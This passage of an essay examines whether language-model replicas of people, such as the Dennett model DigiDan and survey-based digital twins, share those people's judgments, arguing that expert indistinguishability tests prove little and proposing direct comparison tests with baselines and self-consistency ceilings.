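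Even at a score of 0.319, though, most of the content is unmatched. The two measures also rank some models differently. On Reddit, GPT-5 came notably close to the users' content, probably because its long replies covered more of their points. But it did poorly at passing as the user because it sounded like an assistant, so a developer choosing by indistinguishability would have rejected it.

In chat, the imitation's replies scored higher than the users' own on a measure that combined how well a reply fitted the conversation with how well it fitted the user's past behaviour. The imitation was in this sense more in character than the person, as DigiDan was on robots.

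### Scores for staying in character

Researchers who build role-playing models often use automatic scores for how well a reply suits a character. *Character-R1* (2026) trains models with a reward for finding and checking the character's attributes, such as worldview and hidden secrets, before replying. This is sensible for an invented character, because the description is the only source for what the character thinks. But a living person can give answers that don't fit the description.

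A reply's score may not reflect whether it matches the person's actual answer. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a language model rates replies for consistency with a persona's identity, style and knowledge, and strictly penalises neutral "on one hand, on the other hand" answers. A philosopher who had become undecided would lose points for saying so. One prompt in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) suggests that the judge consider how a reply approaches the task, its attitude toward the other speaker and its wording. A reply could do well on all of these and still reach a conclusion the person rejects.

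The choice of texts for comparison matters too. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), on imitations of social media influencers, found that automatic scores agreed better with human judgment when the scorer compared replies with separate material from the same influencer, rather than with the material the model had used to write them. Reusing the model's material tended to reward superficial matches. But the study checked the scores against other people's impressions, and the Dennett experts' impressions were wrong on robots.

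In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) distinguishes consistency with a persona from accuracy about how someone interprets new situations, and argues that current memory benchmarks don't test the second separately. Gulaya develops software for representing people to AI systems, so has a stake in the distinction, but other results support it.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide the best of these in *HumanLM*. They compared ways of training a small model to reply as particular users of sites such as YouTube, Amazon and Reddit would, and scored each reply by how well its main points matched those of the user's real reply. The untrained model averaged 9.5 out of 100, and fine-tuning it to imitate users' replies lowered this to 6.5. Wu and colleagues think that a model trained this way picks up surface habits, such as a fondness for emojis, and can miss whether the user agrees or disagrees.

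They then trained the model to work out the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and manner of communicating before it wrote the reply, and rewarded it when these matched the real reply. The average rose to 13.2, which is still very low. Their fine-tuned model covered thousands of users with short profiles, whereas DigiDan learned from one man's collected works. Even so, their fine-tuning is a clear case in which training a model to imitate people made it agree with them less.

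Wu and colleagues also ran a live study in which 111 participants wrote a response to a Reddit post and then compared it with responses that three models had written on their behalf. 55.9% of participants rated the response from the model trained on beliefs and stance as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative. The participants had just written their actual answers, so they didn't have to guess what would be typical of them.

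## The argument from a passed test to shared judgment, premise by premise

Unlike the participants in Wu and colleagues' live study, someone who asks an imitation of Dennett about a new question has no real answer to compare with the model's, and may have only the result of an expert test. To get from that result to trust in the model's verdicts, they have to reason roughly as follows:

1. Experts could not tell the model's answers from the person's.
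2. If the model's judgments had differed from the person's, the experts would have noticed.
3. The questions in the test represent the new questions on which somebody wants to use the model.
4. Whatever made the model's answers match the person's will keep doing so.

Therefore the model would judge new questions as the person would.

Anyone who lets a replica stand in for a thinker because it passed such a test relies on something like this argument. The alignment researchers who want fine-tuned copies of colleagues to criticise research plans would need it too, unless they check the copies against the colleagues themselves. Schwitzgebel and colleagues don't argue this way, and they warned against using DigiDan as a source for Dennett's views.

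Anyone who accepts all four premises should accept the conclusion, but the argument needs all four. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be true, but the test would no longer be a reason to believe it.

### Could the experts tell?

In the Dennett experiment they could, though imperfectly. They did far better than guessing.

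A defender could make the weaker claim that the experts often couldn't tell which answer was Dennett's, which is true but supports only the conclusion that the model often agrees with him. That is little help to someone who needs to know whether it agrees on a particular question. A better defence is that GPT-3 is an old model and a current one would probably do better. But even if a new model passed perfectly, so that Dennett specialists shown five answers picked his exactly 20% of the time, the rest of the argument would still need defending.

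### Would they have noticed a different view?

Specialists know a philosopher's views as well as his style, and they reject answers because of their content. None of the Dennett experts mistook the answer that called consciousness a great unmeasured force for Dennett's. A philosopher who has published for fifty years has put most of his opinions on record, so an expert's picture of him should be largely right. It is reasonable to expect experts to notice when a model disagrees with his best-known views.

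But the experts compare each text with their picture of the person, and they notice what seems unlike him. They have no independent way to notice what is false of him. What they see depends on how both answers relate to that picture:

| The person's answer | The model's answer | What the expert sees |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the picture | Fits the picture | Two plausible answers, which probably agree |
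| Fits the picture | Conflicts with it | A disagreement, with the model in the wrong |
| Conflicts with it | Fits the picture | A disagreement, with the person apparently in the wrong |
| Conflicts with it | Conflicts with it | Two implausible answers, which may or may not agree |

Experts can be relied on to catch the model only when the person's answer fits their idea of the person's views and the model's answer doesn't. When the person's answer is the surprising one, as Dennett's was on whether robots could have beliefs, experts may pick the model's answer because it differs from his. If the person has never discussed a question, experts may have no idea of the person's view on it that either answer could contradict.

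A study from 2022 that Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe shows how easily specialists can pass a falsehood that looks right. Gao and others had ChatGPT write scientific abstracts and asked scientists to separate them from real ones. The scientists took 32% of the generated abstracts for genuine. ChatGPT had run no experiments, so any results it reported were invented, but an invented result can look just like a real one. (There were only four judges, all of them authors of the study, so the figure is rough.)

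An answer can also pass without containing a judgment. More experts picked one paragraph about free will than any other, but it stopped before saying whether people have free will, so experts had no verdict to disagree with. If someone had pressed DigiDan for a verdict, it might have given Dennett's or the opposite one.

The experts' ratings didn't make up for this, because they rated the answers only against what Dennett "might say". A philosopher might say many things, some of them incompatible. To learn whether an answer stated his view correctly, the researchers would have had to ask a different question, ideally to Dennett himself.

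How much this matters depends on how often experts miss a disagreement. Suppose a model disagrees with the person on 20 questions out of 100, and experts reject an answer only when they notice a disagreement. If they notice 10 of the 20, they pass 90 answers, of which 10 (11%) misrepresent the person. If they notice 18, they pass 82 answers, of which 2 (about 2%) misrepresent the person. Nobody knows the rate for the Dennett experts, because Dennett never published a verdict on each of the 40 machine answers.

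In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block makes a related objection to the Turing test. He describes how ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot, won over people who weren't suspicious of it, including its creator's secretary, who asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its interrogators are. Whether a model agrees with Dennett doesn't depend on that either, because a more alert panel can change the test result without changing any of the model's opinions.

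### From ten questions to the next one

If the experts would have noticed any difference, then a model that passed on ten questions agreed with the person on all ten. It might still disagree with the person on many similar questions.

Let p be the share of similar questions on which it would disagree. If the tester draws the questions at random, the chance of ten agreements in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

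p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259.

A model that disagreed with the person on about 26% of such questions would still agree on all ten questions of a test one time in twenty, so a perfect score can't rule that model out by the usual 95% standard. After n agreements in a row, the highest disagreement rate that can't be ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is fairly large.

| Agreements in a row | Highest disagreement rate still compatible with them | Chance that the test missed a kind of question making up 2% of the total |
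|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | 10% | 55% |
| 59 | 5% | 30% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.2% |

It takes 59 agreements in a row to bring the limit down to 5%. If the model disagrees even once, it takes 93 questions.

The 25 Dennett specialists made 250 picks between them, but all on the same ten questions. Testing more specialists would have measured more precisely how convincing DigiDan was on those ten questions, but not how convincing it would be on others.

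Random sampling provides the best defence of the claim that the tested questions represent the new ones, because it requires no theory of how the model produces its answers. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) uses it to defend the Turing test in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*. Suppose a machine sensibly answers more than three quarters of the questions drawn at random from everything anyone could ask. A machine that can handle fewer than half of all questions could score this well by luck, but Shieber shows that the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows. With 1,000 questions, it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

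The Dennett team didn't draw their questions at random, and didn't need to for their purpose. Their ten questions represent, at most, the subjects Dennett had already written about. Shieber's threshold is also too low for a replica. A machine that can reply sensibly to half of everything said to it is remarkable, but a replica could agree with a philosopher on half of all yes-or-no questions by guessing at random.

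Without random sampling, a defender can argue that a philosopher's opinions are connected. Someone's view of free will surely affects their view of punishment to some extent, so a model that gets the first right has a better chance with the second. But compatibilists who agree about free will disagree about prison sentences, and a replica would have to reproduce how one person gets from the general view to the particular case.

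The mixture of questions can also change between the test and the use. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions, 20 of them about AI, and the model disagrees with the person on 20. The overall disagreement rate is an impressive 2%. But the 20 disagreements could be the 20 questions about AI, in which case the model disagrees with the person about AI every time. In general, if a kind of question makes up a share w of the test and the overall disagreement rate is d, the rate for that kind could be as high as

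d / w,

up to a maximum of 100%. With d and w both at 2%, the maximum is reached.

Suppose a magazine uses this replica for a column, and half of its readers' questions concern AI. AI questions are then 25 times as common as in the test, and the disagreement rate could rise to 50% without any change in the model. If the test had included no questions about AI, w would be zero and the test would put no limit on disagreement about AI. Many new questions are missing from the test in this way, because a test written from a philosopher's existing work tends to leave out whatever the philosopher hadn't yet considered.

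### Different rules, same answers

If the new questions are random draws from the same pool as the old ones, and neither the model nor the person changes, the test statistics are enough to estimate how often their answers will match, even if nobody knows why they matched before. But when the new questions are of another kind, whether the answers will match depends on how the model arrived at the earlier ones and whether that method would still give the person's answer.

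Here a defender faces a problem that philosophers call underdetermination. The same evidence can fit several explanations, which then disagree about cases nobody has observed. Curve fitting gives a simple example. Suppose a rule f produced ten observed values, at the points x₁ to x₁₀. Now take

g(x) = f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − x₁₀).

At each observed point one of the brackets is zero, so g equals f. Everywhere else the two differ, and since c can be any nonzero number, they can differ by any amount.

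A philosopher might have written about eight proposed bans, including bans on boxing, smoking and sugary drinks, and opposed them all. One model of her might have learned to oppose any ban that stops adults from doing things to themselves, a second to oppose any ban without good evidence that it works, and a third to oppose all bans. All three match her verdicts in the eight cases, and fine-tuning could make each write like her.

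Then somebody asks about banning smoking in cars with children inside, and shows that such bans work. The models whose answers depend on adults' choices or on evidence can support the ban, but the one that simply opposes bans can't. If new evidence shows that a ban on boxing would prevent a great deal of brain damage, the model based on evidence switches to supporting that ban, while the one based on adults' choices still opposes it. A specialist who had read only the eight original answers couldn't have said which model was hers.

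The best reply is that a corpus contains reasons as well as verdicts. If our philosopher spends three chapters on the freedom to harm oneself, a model that has learned only to oppose bans will fit her writings badly. Training also favours rules that apply widely, because a model can't store a separate rule for every sentence. So a large corpus excludes many possible rules, including absurd ones like g with an enormous c.

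Still, philosophers usually give several reasons for a conclusion and seldom say which matters most if they conflict. Our philosopher may have written in every chapter that bans restrict freedom and don't work. As long as both are true of every ban she discusses, her books can't show what she would say about a ban that restricts freedom but works, and she may not know herself until somebody asks.

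People also face underdetermination when they predict what a friend would say. They often manage, but they can ask the friend and be corrected. A fine-tuned model has to fill the gap with what it has already learned, mostly from other people's writing, so where the corpus leaves the philosopher's view open, the model is likely to supply a common one. Its match with the philosopher can also vary on questions it has already faced. DigiDan drew its words partly at random, and some of its answers to the same question contradicted each other.

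### Block's machine

Block is better known for an imaginary machine that passes the Turing test without thinking. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible. To keep those contributions convincing, the team writes them as a specific person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha answering silly questions from her nephew.

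The machine only looks up its replies. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds every listed conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on for an hour. The replies make sense whatever the interrogator says, but Block judges that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

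He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he appears to play brilliantly, although the grandmasters are really playing each other.

Block was arguing about intelligence, and his conclusion doesn't transfer directly to agreement. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, illustrates the difference with two comparisons. Some philosophers think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a person can show all the outward signs and be faking. Others think it is like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake by speaking perfect Italian for an hour, because speaking that way is what fluency is.

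A machine could agree with a person's judgments, just as it could be fluent, whether or not it is intelligent. If the programmers wrote down exactly what Aunt Bertha would say to everything, the machine would agree with her on everything. Someone who wanted only her verdicts would have no reason to care whether the machine was intelligent.

The nephew would have trouble with topics the list doesn't cover. Block considers the objection that a machine with last year's list couldn't discuss the latest events in the Middle East. He replies that an intelligent being needn't know the news, and that the programmers could choose to imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years. This is a good reply about intelligence, but it doesn't help the nephew, who may want to know what his aunt thinks of the latest events. Jones has a similar problem if one of the grandmasters goes home, because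 he then has to find the next move himself.

Shieber answers Block by pointing out that nobody could build the machine. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so the list soon becomes too big for the universe to hold. Physicists' estimates suggest that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, which Shieber raises to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous. English carries about one bit per letter, so a list covering conversations of 670 letters, or roughly 140 words, would exceed even that limit. Less than a minute of talk is therefore enough to expose a machine that has only memorised its replies.

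That calculation holds only if the interrogator can say anything. In a test with ten fixed questions, the list needs only ten entries. If a good student of Dennett learned the questions in advance, wrote 40 paragraphs of answers and stored them in a file, a program that printed the right paragraphs could do as well as DigiDan or better. The file would be about 3,000 words long, and the program could not answer an eleventh question.

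DigiDan was not such a file. The team wrote the questions after the fine-tuning, and their search for matching strings showed that the model wasn't simply reciting. But they knew this from how they had built the model and from examining its text, and couldn't have learned it from the experts' votes alone.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* has critics. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, for example, argues that the imaginary machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not the process inside it. A user of a replica doesn't have to settle this dispute. The process matters to them because it determines how the replica will answer questions nobody has asked it yet.

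### Mimics

Block's machine is imaginary, but language models do learn by imitating text. Schwitzgebel (2026) devotes a chapter of *AI and Consciousness* to what this means for claims that they are conscious. He argues that nobody knows whether advanced AI systems are conscious or soon will be, and his mimicry argument removes one reason for thinking they are.

Mimicry in animals shows how the argument works. A wasp's yellow and black stripes are a sign that it can sting, but hoverflies have similar stripes and no sting. Birds that had learned to avoid wasps also left striped hoverflies alone, so the stripes spread. Once we know this, we can explain a hoverfly's stripes without supposing that it can sting, and the stripes stop being evidence that it can.

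In people, fluent talk about feelings is good evidence of feelings. But a language model is trained to produce what people would write, which would explain its fluent talk whether or not it felt anything. This doesn't show that the model has no feelings.

When Dennett wrote a wry paragraph about free will, the tone and the opinion came from the same man, so a reader who recognised his tone had some reason to expect his opinion too. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the features by which readers recognise Dennett, such as his vocabulary and favourite examples. These can then appear in a paragraph even if he would not have reached its conclusion, so they are weaker evidence of his judgment there than in a letter he wrote.

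They are still some evidence, because the training also rewards the model for predicting Dennett's conclusions wherever he stated them, whereas the hoverfly gained nothing from imitating the sting as well. The comparison with the hoverfly is closest on new questions, where the model could learn Dennett's manner from the corpus but not his conclusion.

Consciousness and agreement also differ in how easily anyone can check them. *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, by David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel in Nautilus, discusses a test proposed by the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner. Schneider and Turner would stop an AI from learning about human ideas of consciousness, so that it couldn't copy them, and then see whether it came up with notions such as souls or body swapping by itself.

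Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that the test would persuade hardly anyone. People who think consciousness requires a biological brain would still be unimpressed, and people who readily credit machines with consciousness wouldn't need the test. Testing for agreement with a living philosopher avoids this difficulty, because even someone deeply sceptical about machines can ask the philosopher and the model the same question and compare their answers.

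### Dennett's quick probe

The strongest reply to all this comes from Dennett (2004), whose essay *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, argues that people imagine the Turing test to be orders of magnitude easier than it is. A conversation can turn to any subject, so a machine would need an enormous range of abilities to keep up. Dennett's quick-probe assumption is that nothing could win Turing's game without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. A short conversation can therefore reveal a great deal. Shieber quotes him as calling the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and defying anyone to improve on it.

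He explained the idea with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them almost certainly offers thousands of other things, so a visitor can learn a lot by checking only a few.

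A conversation works in the same way. The book blog stevereads (2010), in a review of the collection in which Dennett reprinted the essay, lists humour, experience of the world and a grasp of what lies behind a question among the things a good conversationalist needs. If an interrogator can choose among 20 follow-ups at each of five turns, there are 20⁵ possible paths, or 3.2 million, and nobody can prepare a machine for each one separately. Even simple questions can work well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, not very subtle questions easily exposed the programs entered in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, in the last decade of the twentieth century.

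A defender of expert tests could apply the same reasoning to DigiDan. Writing a paragraph that a specialist accepts as Dennett's takes knowledge of his positions, his opponents and his sense of humour. A model that can do this on consciousness, God and animal suffering has probably learned enough of Dennett's thinking that its answers on other subjects should resemble his too. Even if many rules could produce the same answers, a demanding enough test should eliminate the shallow ones.

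But the defence depends on free questioning, which the Dennett experiment lacked. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes Turing's unrestricted test as involving conversation on any subject. The Dennett experts had ten subjects chosen for them, all close to what Dennett had written about. Jones and Bergen point out that interrogators in a Turing test can also "drill down on perceived weaknesses", but a Dennett expert who suspected that the answer about free will was empty couldn't ask DigiDan to finish it.

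If follow-up questions had been allowed, an expert could have asked whether an addict who can give reasons for taking heroin has free will, then whether the law should punish the addict, and then how that answer fits something Dennett said in *Freedom Evolves*. Each reply would have to be consistent with the earlier ones, so a model that had learned only Dennett's phrases would soon contradict itself. A single paragraph of about 80 words can end before any contradiction appears.

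Preparation can also undermine a test. Dennett admitted that a small town could pass his test for great cities by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. His test works only because no town has a reason to do this. The builder of an imitation model has one, because fine-tuning is meant to reproduce the features by which readers recognise an author.

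Dennett knew how misleading a restricted test could be. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a summary of Dennett's essay posted to an early AI mailing list, includes among the essay's conclusions that "cheapened versions" of Turing's test were everywhere. One of Dennett's examples was CYRUS, a program by the computer scientist Janet Kolodner that answered questions as Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. It did well on questions about Vance's meetings and travels, but when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it couldn't answer, although it could handle many similar questions. He concluded that it is very hard to judge what such a system can do from a sample of its answers. DigiDan was far more capable than CYRUS, but a user who has seen ten good paragraphs from it faces much the same difficulty in judging what it can do.

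Real conversations don't always include the probing that Dennett had in mind. Jones and Bergen's interrogators rarely tested knowledge or reasoning. A pass is stronger evidence when the interrogators have tried hard to find a weakness.

Another objection is that a system might be good at conversation and little else. *The flawed Turing test*, an online essay, imagines "super-chatterbots" whose plans sound good and fail when anyone tries them. It cites Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without showing any other sign of intelligence. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because models that converse well have become good at many other things, as we would expect from Dennett's assumption.

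Even if the quick probe fully succeeded, it would not establish agreement. Free questioning can show that whoever is answering thinks well, but someone who thinks well can hold almost any position in philosophy. Dennett and Chalmers disagreed about consciousness for decades, and either could have passed any Turing test. Jones and Bergen say the Turing test measures whether a system can stand in for a person "without an interlocutor noticing the difference". A clever impostor can meet that standard for months in someone's correspondence while giving advice that the real person would never have given.

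An unrestricted conversation with Dennett specialists would be a stronger test, because the model would have to defend his views against many kinds of objections. Passing it would be strong evidence that the model understood Dennett's arguments in detail. But the specialists would still be judging the answers by what they believe about him, so they couldn't test whether the model shared a view he had recently formed and told nobody about.

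In a later essay, *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett defends Turing's approach as scientific. Whatever thinking is, he says, we should be able to observe it through its effects. He compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it indisputable whether the ball went in when that would otherwise be a delicate judgment. By that standard, someone who wants to know whether a model shares a philosopher's judgments should compare the judgments the two make.

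### How much evidence a pass provides

A pass on familiar subjects is some evidence of shared judgment. The model is then unlikely to be writing generic philosophy with a few of the person's phrases added, because experts tend to catch that. In further support, Wang and colleagues found that training a model to pass as a user also brought the content of its replies closer to the user's. When experts reject an answer because it contradicts a view that the person has defended for decades and still holds, they have found a real disagreement between the model and the person. A developer can use an expert test to discard replicas that make many such mistakes.

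How far a pass should raise someone's confidence depends on how much more often agreeing answers fool experts than disagreeing ones do. By Bayes' rule,

odds of agreement after a pass = odds before × (chance that an agreeing answer passes ÷ chance that a disagreeing answer passes).

Suppose that on a familiar subject, 60% of answers that agree with the person pass the test, and 20% of answers that disagree do. The ratio of these pass rates is 3, so a user who began with even odds should be 75% confident that an answer which passed agrees with the person. On a subject the person has never discussed, the experts may not know of any view of the person's to compare the answers with. If 40% of both kinds of answer pass, the ratio is 1 and the user's confidence stays at 50%.

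When the person has changed position without publishing the new view, the ratio can fall below 1. If 20% of agreeing answers pass and 44% of disagreeing ones do, roughly as in the votes on robots, a pass should lower the user's confidence from 50% to about 31%. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. To know which case applies, the user has to find out whether the person has written about the question and still holds the same view.

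## New questions and tests that compare the model's judgment with the person's

A question is new if the person's current answer isn't in the corpus, because they hadn't addressed it or have since changed their mind. The corpus helps more with some new questions than others. For example, a model trained on a philosopher's books may do well on a familiar problem worded differently but badly on a dispute that began last month.

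### From a fresh wording to a long argument

Nora Feld, an invented moral philosopher, has argued for thirty years that people should keep their promises even when breaking them would do slightly more good. Somebody has fine-tuned a model on everything she has published.

The easiest new questions restate an old theme in new words. For example, a reader who said he would attend a colleague's retirement party asks Feld whether he may skip it because a friend has offered him a concert ticket. Feld has never written about retirement parties, but she has discussed dozens of similar cases, so the answer she typically gives in those cases is very probably the one she would give here.

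Other questions concern a topic Feld has never addressed. She has published nothing about animals, and a student asks her whether zoos should exist. Her theory of promises hardly bears on this. The model will answer fluently anyway, probably with a view that many moral philosophers hold. Feld could easily hold that view too, so the model's answer may match hers.

New evidence can also count against a view she holds. Feld has often claimed that people would stop trusting each other in a society that readily let them off their promises. If a large study then found more trust in such societies, she could drop the claim, find fault with the study, or reply that promises would bind us even if breaking them did not damage trust. Her books show what she believed before the study, but they show how she responds to contrary evidence only if she has discussed some in print.

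Some questions are about decisions in which the person has something to lose. For example, Feld has promised to teach next year at a small college near her home, and a famous university then offers her twice the salary. Everything she has written implies that she should refuse. What she does may depend on her mortgage, so a model that applied her principles perfectly could still predict her decision wrongly.

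The hardest test may be a long argument with objections. A critic asks Feld whether a promise made at twenty still binds someone at sixty who no longer holds any of the values behind it. She says it does. The critic points out that she once defended a monk who left his order. She can give up the general rule, make an exception for vows, or take back her defense of the monk, and the critic will have an objection to each. After a few such exchanges, two people who started with the same theory can hold very different views.

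This order is rough. For example, the zoo question would be easier than the party question if nearly everybody agreed about zoos. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that language models fundamentally can't simulate people in scenarios too far beyond their training data. The argument concerns psychology experiments and models from 2025 or earlier, and only a test can show where "too far" begins for a current model of Feld. It is still a good reason to report the results for each kind of question separately.

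### How to run the direct test

The direct test compares what the person concludes with what the model concludes. The tester writes the questions after the model's training has ended, with several dozen of each kind, since ten agreements in a row rule out very little. It then goes like this:

1. Feld answers every question in private, before she has seen anything the model says about it. She gives a conclusion (which may be "undecided") and her main reason, and the tester locks her answers away.
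2. The model answers each question several times, and the tester records the conclusion it reaches most often.
3. An editor rewrites all the answers in the same flat prose and removes jokes, pet phrases and favourite examples.
4. At least two raters, who don't know which answer came from which source, compare Feld's answer with the model's. They decide whether the conclusions match, and then whether the main reasons match.
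5. A few weeks later, Feld answers the questions again, in a different order and without looking at her first answers.

The raters don't have to know Feld's work. Nobody asks them which answer sounds like her, so they can't prefer a typical answer to the one she actually gave. On the question about robots, a careful reader who had never heard of Dennett could have seen that DigiDan's most popular answer disagreed with his.

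It would help to include decoy pairs, in which the second answer comes from another philosopher. These would show how often raters call two answers the same when they came from people with different views.

Reasons are harder to compare than conclusions. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three annotators trained in legal philosophy read 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices and classified each on fourteen dimensions, such as whether it followed the text of a law or its purpose. Each dimension had three options, and any two annotators chose the same one 69% of the time on average, but only 51% of the time on the hardest dimension. A tester should therefore publish how often the raters agreed, and score reasons separately from conclusions.

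Scoring the reasons is worth the effort. Feld and the model might both want to close the zoos, Feld because keepers break an implied promise to animals they have raised, and the model because the animals suffer. They would probably disagree about a zoo where the animals were happy but the keepers kept leaving.

Nobody appears to have published a test like this with a living philosopher. The live study by Wu and colleagues came close, but its participants judged the likeness themselves and knew which reply was their own.

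### What to compare the score with

Suppose the model reaches Feld's conclusion on 70 questions out of 100. When Feld answers again, she repeats her own conclusion on 82. The 82% is her self-consistency ceiling, and it matters because we can't blame a model for failing to match answers that Feld herself doesn't repeat. Dividing one figure by the other gives

70 / 82 = 0.85,

which sounds excellent.

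The tester then puts the same questions to the general model, without any of Feld's writing, and it agrees with her on 68. Nearly everything the replica got right, it could have got right without knowing who Feld was. Between the general model and the ceiling there were 14 points to gain, and the replica gained two of them, or 14%:

(70 − 68) / (82 − 68) = 0.14.

Even those two points may be due to chance. If there were 20 questions on which exactly one model matched Feld, the replica matched him on 11 and the general model on 9. If each model were equally likely to be the one that matched, the replica would get 11 or more about 41% of the time. But if the general model had scored 40, the same 0.85 would have been impressive, because the replica would have closed 71% of the distance.

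Several baselines besides a general model are worth having. If Feld answers "no" to 60% of questions about whether something is permissible, a program that always prints "no" will agree with her on 60% of them. Giving the most common answer among moral philosophers may match hers even more often. Comparing the model with one trained on someone else's books shows whether it matters that the books are Feld's, and comparing it with an old colleague who guesses her answers shows whether it predicts them better than a person who knows her.

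The ceiling is less solid than its name suggests. Imagine that on every yes-or-no question Feld leans one way, and gives the answer she leans toward nine times out of ten. Her two answers match if both follow the lean or both go against it, which happens with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

A model that always gave the answer Feld leans toward would match her 90% of the time, more often than she matches herself, so a very good model could beat the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the time between the two sessions, because Feld may remember her answers after two days and may have changed her mind after two years.

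### Interviews with a thousand Americans

Direct tests on ordinary people are much more advanced. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. They put each transcript in a language model's prompt and had the model answer surveys as that person. The study became known for a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Like the 0.85 for Feld, that figure is a ratio, here the model's accuracy in matching participants' answers divided by the participants' own consistency when they answered again two weeks later.

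The team has since revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 and adding several baselines. The table shows agreement on 150 core survey questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages in the same way as for Feld, with the sample's most common answer as the baseline.

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person | Divided by the ceiling | Distance from baseline to ceiling closed |
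|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 | – |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

A ratio of 0.87 is less remarkable than it looks, because giving everybody the same answer already yields 0.75. The interviews still closed about half of the remaining gap to 1, far more than the replica of Feld did.

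Park and colleagues also tested whether the model's predictions depended on how people talked. They replaced each transcript with a bullet-pointed summary that kept the facts but dropped the person's own phrasing. Agreement fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the model could predict people's answers almost as well without their voice. Judges rely heavily on voice when they try to recognise a person's writing.

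The team had removed survey questions that overlapped with the interviews, but many of the remaining questions were still not very new. Participants had stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews, and had given some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably won't report having a supervisor at work.

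The model did worse at predicting how the participants would play five economic games for real money, in which they decided how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction, the model with the interview and survey answers was off by 0.29 on average. With demographics alone it was off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everybody gave 0.28. The participants were fairly consistent, since their own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21. The two-hour interview about a person's life evidently didn't help the model predict what that person would do with money. The simulated people's choices were closer than the real people's to the ones that earned the most.

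### Digital twins and new studies

Peng and colleagues put their digital twins, each built from over 500 survey answers, in a harder position. Their 19 studies were entirely new to the participants, and some used material nobody had used before. For each outcome they scored a twin's accuracy as

1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale.

If the person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

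The twins averaged 0.748 on this measure, but that does not mean they were right three times out of four, because random answers scored 0.629. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with fourteen demographic facts. The latter score was not significantly different from the full twin's. Almost all of the twins' accuracy therefore came from knowing how people in general answer.

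The correlation between twins and people was weak, about 0.20, but higher than the 0.145 for demographics alone, so the personal answers helped a little in predicting who would score higher than whom.

It isn't obvious why these twins did so much worse than the models with interviews. Part of the reason is probably that the questions were new. The model probably matters too, since Claude Opus 5.5 is much more recent than anything available when the twins first appeared. Peng and colleagues also point out that the interview study computed its correlations across questions for each participant, while they computed theirs across participants for each question. Nearly everyone rates murder as worse than littering, so a model that predicted only this would correlate well with any given person across the two questions, but it couldn't predict which of two people minded littering more.

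Later work on questionnaire twins shows the same gap between accuracy and individual prediction. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran several newer models on 17 tasks with people from the same pool. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%, but most correlations for single items were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than with random answers. The twins' answers were also more sensible than people's. In a vaccination scenario, roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but five of the models refused it for between 0.2% and 9.4% of the people they imitated.

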